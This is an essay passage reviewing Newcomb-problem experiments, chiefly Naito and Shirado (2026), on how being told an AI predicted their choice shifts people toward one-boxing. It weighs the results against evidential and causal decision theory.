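Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, ran four experiments with 1,305 participants in all. In three of them, Box A held $1, and Box B held $3 if an AI system had predicted that the participant would take only Box B. The experimenters deliberately didn't tell participants how accurate the AI was, and it made no real predictions. In the first study, for example, it always "predicted" one-boxing.

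The first study had 200 participants. Half learned that an AI had predicted their choice, and they saw a robot whose eyes followed their cursor. The other half learned that a spinning wheel had determined the contents of Box B. In the AI group, 41 per cent took one box, compared with 26 per cent in the wheel group.

The second study divided 601 people into four groups. One group was told only that an AI had made a prediction, while another first exchanged eight messages with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The chatbot asked about a recent expensive purchase, luck, risk and regret, then described the participant's personality and claimed to know what she would do next. One-boxing was about as common after the chat (42 per cent) as without it (45 per cent). In the other two groups, with a random generator, 15.3 per cent of people one-boxed.

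Pooling the two studies, Naito and Shirado estimate that an AI predictor multiplied the odds of giving up the sure dollar, meaning the number of one-boxers per two-boxer, by 3.39 (95 per cent confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). The ratio differed considerably between the studies, at about 2.0 in the first and 4.3 in the second, largely because more people took one box with the spinning wheel than with the random generator. People also gave up the dollar when the contents were random, which neither EDT nor CDT can explain.

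Of all the comparisons in these experiments, the one between the two AI groups comes closest to varying only the method of prediction. Questioning by a chatbot made no clear difference to what people chose or to how accurate they thought the AI was. On average, they estimated that it would predict their choice correctly 62.9 times in 100 after the chat and 62.1 times without it. People in the random groups gave estimates close to 50.

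These estimates cast doubt on the idea that one-boxers were following EDT. Since K is a third of M, EDT recommends taking one box only if R is above two-thirds. If R is 0.62, the expected value is $1.86 for one box and $2.14 for both, so EDT recommends taking both, as CDT does. One-boxers and two-boxers gave similar estimates. Some one-boxers may have thought the AI was accurate enough for EDT to recommend one box, but the averages suggest that many did not.

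Naito and Shirado interpret the results as a shift towards evidential reasoning. Their statistical model of the choices fits best when it mixes evidential and causal reasoning, though only slightly better than with evidential reasoning alone. The model also allows for random error, so it can account for the choices of people who take one box when their own estimates favour taking both.

Some participants' explanations fit neither theory. One participant thought the AI would regard them as risk-averse and "tried to do the opposite of what the AI would expect" by taking one box. But if the AI had predicted two-boxing, Box B was empty and taking it alone would pay nothing. Another participant did reason much as a follower of EDT would, deciding that because the AI was accurate, one-boxing was the only way to get the most money.

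Naito and Shirado calculate that one-boxing reduced earnings by between 10.7 per cent, if the AI always predicted one-boxing, and 42.9 per cent, if it always predicted two-boxing. For both figures, they assume that the prediction does not depend on what the person is like. If the predictor really were right 90 per cent of the time, one-boxers would average $2.70 and two-boxers $1.30.

### Five rounds with a fixed prediction

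In the fourth study, 201 people played five rounds each, with feedback after every round. Without their knowledge, the AI always predicted one-boxing for about half of them and two-boxing for the others. One-boxing stayed roughly constant in the first group but declined in the group predicted to two-box. In the last round, 30.6 per cent of that group still took one box, twice the rate with the random generator in the second study.

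A chooser who has seen the AI predict two-boxing four times in a row has good evidence that Box B is empty whatever she does, so EDT also recommends taking both boxes. In any round before the last, she may still have a causal reason to one-box if she thinks the AI learns from her choices.

The fixed predictions also seemed to improve. The share of correct predictions rose from 50.7 to 59.2 per cent, although the AI had not changed, because more people took both boxes when the AI kept predicting that they would. Someone who always one-boxes while the AI always predicts one-boxing will see five correct predictions out of five, and will never find out that the box would have been full whatever they chose.

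### A recruiter, a phone company and a freelancing site

Naito and Shirado's third study used three imaginary stories and 303 participants. Each participant read one story with an AI predictor, one with a human expert as the predictor and one with no predictor. Participants chose the equivalent of one-boxing in 10.6 per cent of cases with no predictor, 26.7 per cent with an AI and 36.6 per cent with a human expert.

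The AI versions described three prediction methods. A company had used data on many past job candidates to predict whether an applicant would attend interviews elsewhere. A phone provider had used a customer's demographics and past usage to predict whether she was a low-data user, and she then had to decide whether to claim a free data coupon. A freelancing site had studied users' histories and built psychological models of them to predict who would apply for one task and who for two.

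The stories roughly involve prediction by group, by a mixture of group and record, and by a model of the person. The size of the effect varied between the stories, but so did the sacrifice, the prize and the possible reasons for accepting or declining. We therefore can't attribute the differences in effect to the method.

The higher figure for human experts is also hard to interpret, because some participants objected to any use of AI. One did not want to work for a company that let an AI make hiring decisions. Such a person may attend another interview because she no longer wants the first job, whatever she thinks of the AI's accuracy. Other participants seem to have missed that the decision was final. One wrote that "the AI will screen me out if I try to apply to both", although the story said that the site had already decided.

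### What the choices can and cannot settle

People who one-box because they think their choice affects the contents of the box may be following CDT but misunderstanding the problem. The philosopher Dilip Ninan argued in 2014 that even someone who understands the problem should give some small credence to such an influence, and that CDT may then recommend taking one box. The credence has to exceed K/M, which is 8 per cent in Shafir and Tversky's experiment and a third in Naito and Shirado's. A small credence therefore explains less of the one-boxing in these experiments than it would with the usual sums.

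Even if a large majority of well-informed people one-boxed, that would not show that one-boxing is rational, since most people make some mistakes about probability and choice. Knowing how often people one-box would, however, help a predictor that bases its predictions on the groups people belong to.

The table lists what participants were told in the experiments with boxes or the equivalent game show. It leaves out the random groups and the repeated game.

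| Experiment | What participants heard about the method | Stated accuracy | K/M | Took one box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafir and Tversky | A program analysed their earlier answers | 92% for one-boxers, 83% for two-boxers | 0.08 | 65% |
| *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, first experiment | Nothing | No errors in two million | 0.001 | 85% |
| The same, second experiment | A machine used information collected beforehand | No errors in two million | 0.001 | 34% |
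| Naito and Shirado, first study | An AI predicted their choice | None | 0.33 | 41% |
| Naito and Shirado, second study, no chat | An AI predicted their choice | None | 0.33 | 45% |
| Naito and Shirado, second study, with chat | A chatbot questioned them first | None | 0.33 | 42% |

None of these experiments compares simulation, group statistics and past choices at the same stated accuracy. Experimenters could do this by assigning people at random to one of the three methods, with identical payoffs and a stated accuracy of 90 per cent for both one-boxers and two-boxers. If 45 per cent of people one-boxed under one method and 55 per cent under another, the experiment would need about 390 people for each method to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

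Participants might find some methods harder to believe than others, and few would accept that a computer had simulated their thoughts. The experimenters would therefore need to ask each person how accurate she thought the predictor was at predicting her, whether she thought her choice could still affect what was in the box, and, in the simulation group, whether she thought she might be the simulation. If people in that group one-boxed more often than others who gave the same answers to the first two questions, the experimenters could use the answers to the third to help judge whether uncertainty about being the simulation explained the difference.
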